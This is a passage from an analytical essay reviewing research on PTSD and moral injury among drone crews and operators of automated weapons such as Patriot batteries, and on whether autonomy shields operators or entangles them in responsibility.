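Most of the evidence on remote killing comes from the crews of armed or surveillance drones. *Drone Personnel* (2017) summarizes two early American studies, one by Otto and Webber and the other by Chappelle and McDonald. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) reports a much larger study.

| Study | People | Measure | Result |
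|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber, 2013 | 709 drone pilots, compared with pilots of crewed aircraft | Diagnoses or counselling for several mental health problems, 2003 to 2011 | About 1 in 12 drone pilots; no significant difference in rates of diagnosis |
| Chappelle and McDonald, 2012 | 670 drone pilots and 751 pilots of crewed aircraft | Symptoms showing a high risk of PTSD | 5% of drone pilots, 1% of the others |
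| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 drone operators among 678,548 enlisted soldiers | PTSD diagnoses, 2012 to 2014 | 3.26% of drone operators, 6.87% of the others |

The results differ partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Nelson and colleagues compared drone operators with the rest of the enlisted Army, including infantry. The drone operators were younger and less likely to have been in combat. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found that they were 34 percent less likely to receive a diagnosis over a given period. Doctors also screened them less often, but those who took the screening questionnaire scored about the same as other soldiers.

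None of the three studies measured moral injury, and PTSD is a poor substitute for it. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) overstate the problem in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* when they argue that drone operators often fail to qualify for a PTSD diagnosis because nobody threatened their lives. The current criteria count repeated exposure to disturbing details through a screen if it is part of a person's work. But an operator who despises himself could still score low on a PTSD questionnaire if he sleeps well and doesn't startle easily.

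Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo of the US Air Force interviewed drone pilots for a year, and about 74 percent reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Previous combat experience made little difference. An emotional reaction is not a moral injury, though, and it might be more worrying if most pilots had reported no reaction.

Surveys of military groups beyond operators suggest that morally troubling events are common and lasting injury is much rarer. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* cites a survey of about 5,000 Canadian military personnel, in which more than half reported such an event on deployment. Those who did were more likely to have had PTSD or major depression in the past year. In a Swedish study, *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 504 veterans, or 26 percent of the sample,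 reported a morally challenging situation. Only eight of the 504, or 1.6 percent, scored high enough to indicate moral injury. Few respondents in either survey are likely to have killed anyone by mistake, so the rate of moral injury among operators who have could be much higher.

Two American projects may fill some of the gaps. Congress ordered the Pentagon to measure moral injury and other conditions in drone pilots and in the people who analyse combat imagery or assess targets, and to report by December 2026, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). Another study, by the Air Force Research Laboratory (2026), treats betrayal as a separate outcome and tests whether support from colleagues or leaders softens the effects of watching combat remotely. The researchers plan 128 analyses. Even if support made no difference, about six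 would appear to show an effect at the usual significance threshold, unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

### Crews that killed by mistake

Studies of drone crews are an imperfect guide to moral injury among the crews of Patriot batteries and warships. A drone crew may watch a man's daily life with his family for weeks and then watch him die. An air defence crew sees a symbol on a screen for a minute or two and learns only later who was inside the aircraft. Drone crews also usually hit the target they meant to hit, so there is little to learn from these studies about the distress of having acted on false information from a computer.

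The record contains little from the crews themselves beyond a few remarks, such as the regrets expressed by May, who shot down one of the Black Hawks, and Butler, who had trained the McCain's helmsmen. These remarks show how each man saw his own part, but not whether he suffered for years. Butler was also speaking to a court about to sentence him, so he had reason to show remorse whatever he felt.

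Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader whose men wounded two of their own in 2009, wrote an essay that is the closest thing to a freely given account. He was still writing about the incident 17 years later. But no automated system had misled him, and he writes mainly about who should make such decisions.

The evidence is too thin to estimate how many operators suffer moral injury after an automated weapon errs, or how much official blame adds to it. Few crews have experienced such an error, so even a thorough study would have to rely more on long interviews than on statistics.

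### Shielded or entangled

Some supporters of autonomous weapons say one benefit is that they would spare soldiers moral injury. Alexander quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that if such weapons "bore the burden of killing", fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury. Massimiliano Cappuccio and two colleagues go further and argue that sparing soldiers this harm makes using the weapons an ethical imperative.

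Alexander offers three arguments that operators may instead become morally enmeshed with the machine, meaning they feel responsible for what it does even when they did not make the decision.

The first argument comes from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool together form a new agent. A chimpanzee with a stick can reach a banana that neither could reach alone. Alexander extends this idea to a Marine and his rifle, and then to an operator and an autonomous weapon. The extension is weak because the Marine chooses what to aim at, but the operator of a fully autonomous weapon may not. Alexander concedes that the argument is open to challenge.

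His second argument is that soldiers grow attached to machines. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for some of them, and in rare cases risked their lives to protect them. But affection for a robot that takes risks on a soldier's behalf does not show that the soldier would feel guilty if the robot killed somebody.

The third argument, based on Williams's example of the truck driver, is the strongest because it does not depend on any theory about machines. People feel responsible for harm they did not control, and Alexander expects the owner of a self-driving car to feel this way if it kills a pedestrian while he is riding in it. Guilt can also be out of proportion to a person's role. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima but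 felt immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who supervise drone swarms, mainly in disaster response. It identifies three risks, drawing on research by Tine Molendijk and colleagues. A constant flow of data can give operators an illusion of control, which collapses when the sensors fail and operators most need to act. They can feel "tragic remorse" even though they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. And if they come to doubt the criteria built into the system, they may stop trusting the organization that told them to rely on it.

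The second of these risks is close to agent-regret. The third could make operators feel betrayed before anyone is blamed. A Patriot soldier who learned that nobody had passed on the pre-war warning about false missile tracks would have had good reason to feel that way.

Alexander and Longo present no new data on operators of autonomous weapons. Both use studies of drone crews, who control every step of an attack, to predict what will happen to people who control much less. The simulated delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues provides some evidence against their predictions. Participants who were left with only one option by the AI felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. But nobody died in that crash, and no investigator asked the participants to explain it.

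Autonomy may well reduce operators' distress on average but still leave some of them badly hurt. The claim that it shields them is least convincing for a weapon with a human in the loop. Scharre's sentence assumes the machine bears the burden of killing, but a rule requiring a person's approval is meant to leave that burden with the person. If the approval is a formality, the operator remains fully responsible for a decision over which they have little control.

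The military ethicist Jai Galliott, one of Cappuccio's two co-authors, has suggested that a system could morally injure operators simply by preventing them from overseeing its use of force in line with their own values.

### What may help

Most of the evidence on recovery concerns other kinds of trauma, so the case for any particular way of helping these operators depends partly on judgments about what probably hurt them.

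A debriefing that cannot lead to punishment lets an operator describe what happened without defending himself. Longo recommends that reviews record the reasons available to the operator at the time and distinguish overload or lack of competence from culpable violations and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. A replay that shows only what investigators learned later would leave out those reasons. Debriefing is not a treatment, however, and in trials a single session of psychological debriefing soon after a trauma has generally failed to prevent PTSD.

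Operators also need to know what the system did. An operator who believes he misread the screen may blame himself less if he learns that the screen was wrong. Where secrecy rules keep this information from the public, a commander could still arrange a classified briefing for the crew. A briefing will probably not remove the crew's agent-regret, and perhaps it should not, but it could stop them from taking on blame that belongs to somebody else.

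The evidence for support from colleagues is somewhat better. Xue and colleagues list social support as a factor that protects against PTSD, and Devitt notes that sharing stories with teammates helps recovery. Alexander suggests copying the US Air Force, which places chaplains and mental health staff inside its drone units. A prosecution makes such support harder to give, because colleagues may also be witnesses. The case against the Fitzgerald's captain ended almost two years after the collision.

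When an institution betrays an operator, only the institution can repair the betrayal. An operator who reads an admission like Vice Admiral Wikoff's after the Gettysburg shootdown learns that his superiors do not think the fault was all his. The admission also has to be true, because telling a careless operator that the system was to blame might comfort him but would deny the victims' families an honest account.

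### Distress and restraint

Some critics of autonomous weapons worry that operators feel too little. Renic and Schwarz argue that these weapons wear down their users' moral agency. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken inhibitions against mass violence. An authority approves the killing, routine turns it into a series of small tasks, and the killers stop seeing the victims as human. With an automated weapon, a computer's recommendation can take the place of the authority. Renic and Schwarz also quote Barack Obama's remark about American drone strikes that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

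*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) discusses a related danger, moral deskilling. Longo explains that people learn practical judgement from difficult cases, so operators who no longer handle such cases may lose the ability to judge them.

The worry fits the Israeli officer who thought of himself as a stamp of approval for Lavender's targets better than it fits a Patriot crew, because soldiers who think they are shooting at a missile are not ignoring anyone's humanity. Renic and Schwarz also base their argument on history, including colonial wars and Vietnam, rather than on measurements of operators.

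Campo's study modestly supports the idea that feeling and restraint go together. According to C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015), he found 22 cases in which drone pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought the situation did not call for a strike or that it would cause too much collateral damage. As a group, the pilots he studied also took killing seriously. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who felt nothing, so it cannot show whether the pilots' feelings made them hold back.

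Devitt looks for a way for operators to feel responsible for what they do without being injured by it. She suggests, for example, that AI could limit how much disturbing footage each operator sees. That might protect analysts who only assess damage after a strike, but it could also keep the people who choose targets from seeing details that would make them stop. Support after the event carries less of this risk, provided that it corrects operators' false beliefs about their own fault and does not teach them to care less about the dead.

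More distress does not reliably produce better decisions either. The day after a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant White, its screen showed missiles that were not real, and its officers were now reluctant to fire. If the missiles had been real, that reluctance could have led to many deaths.
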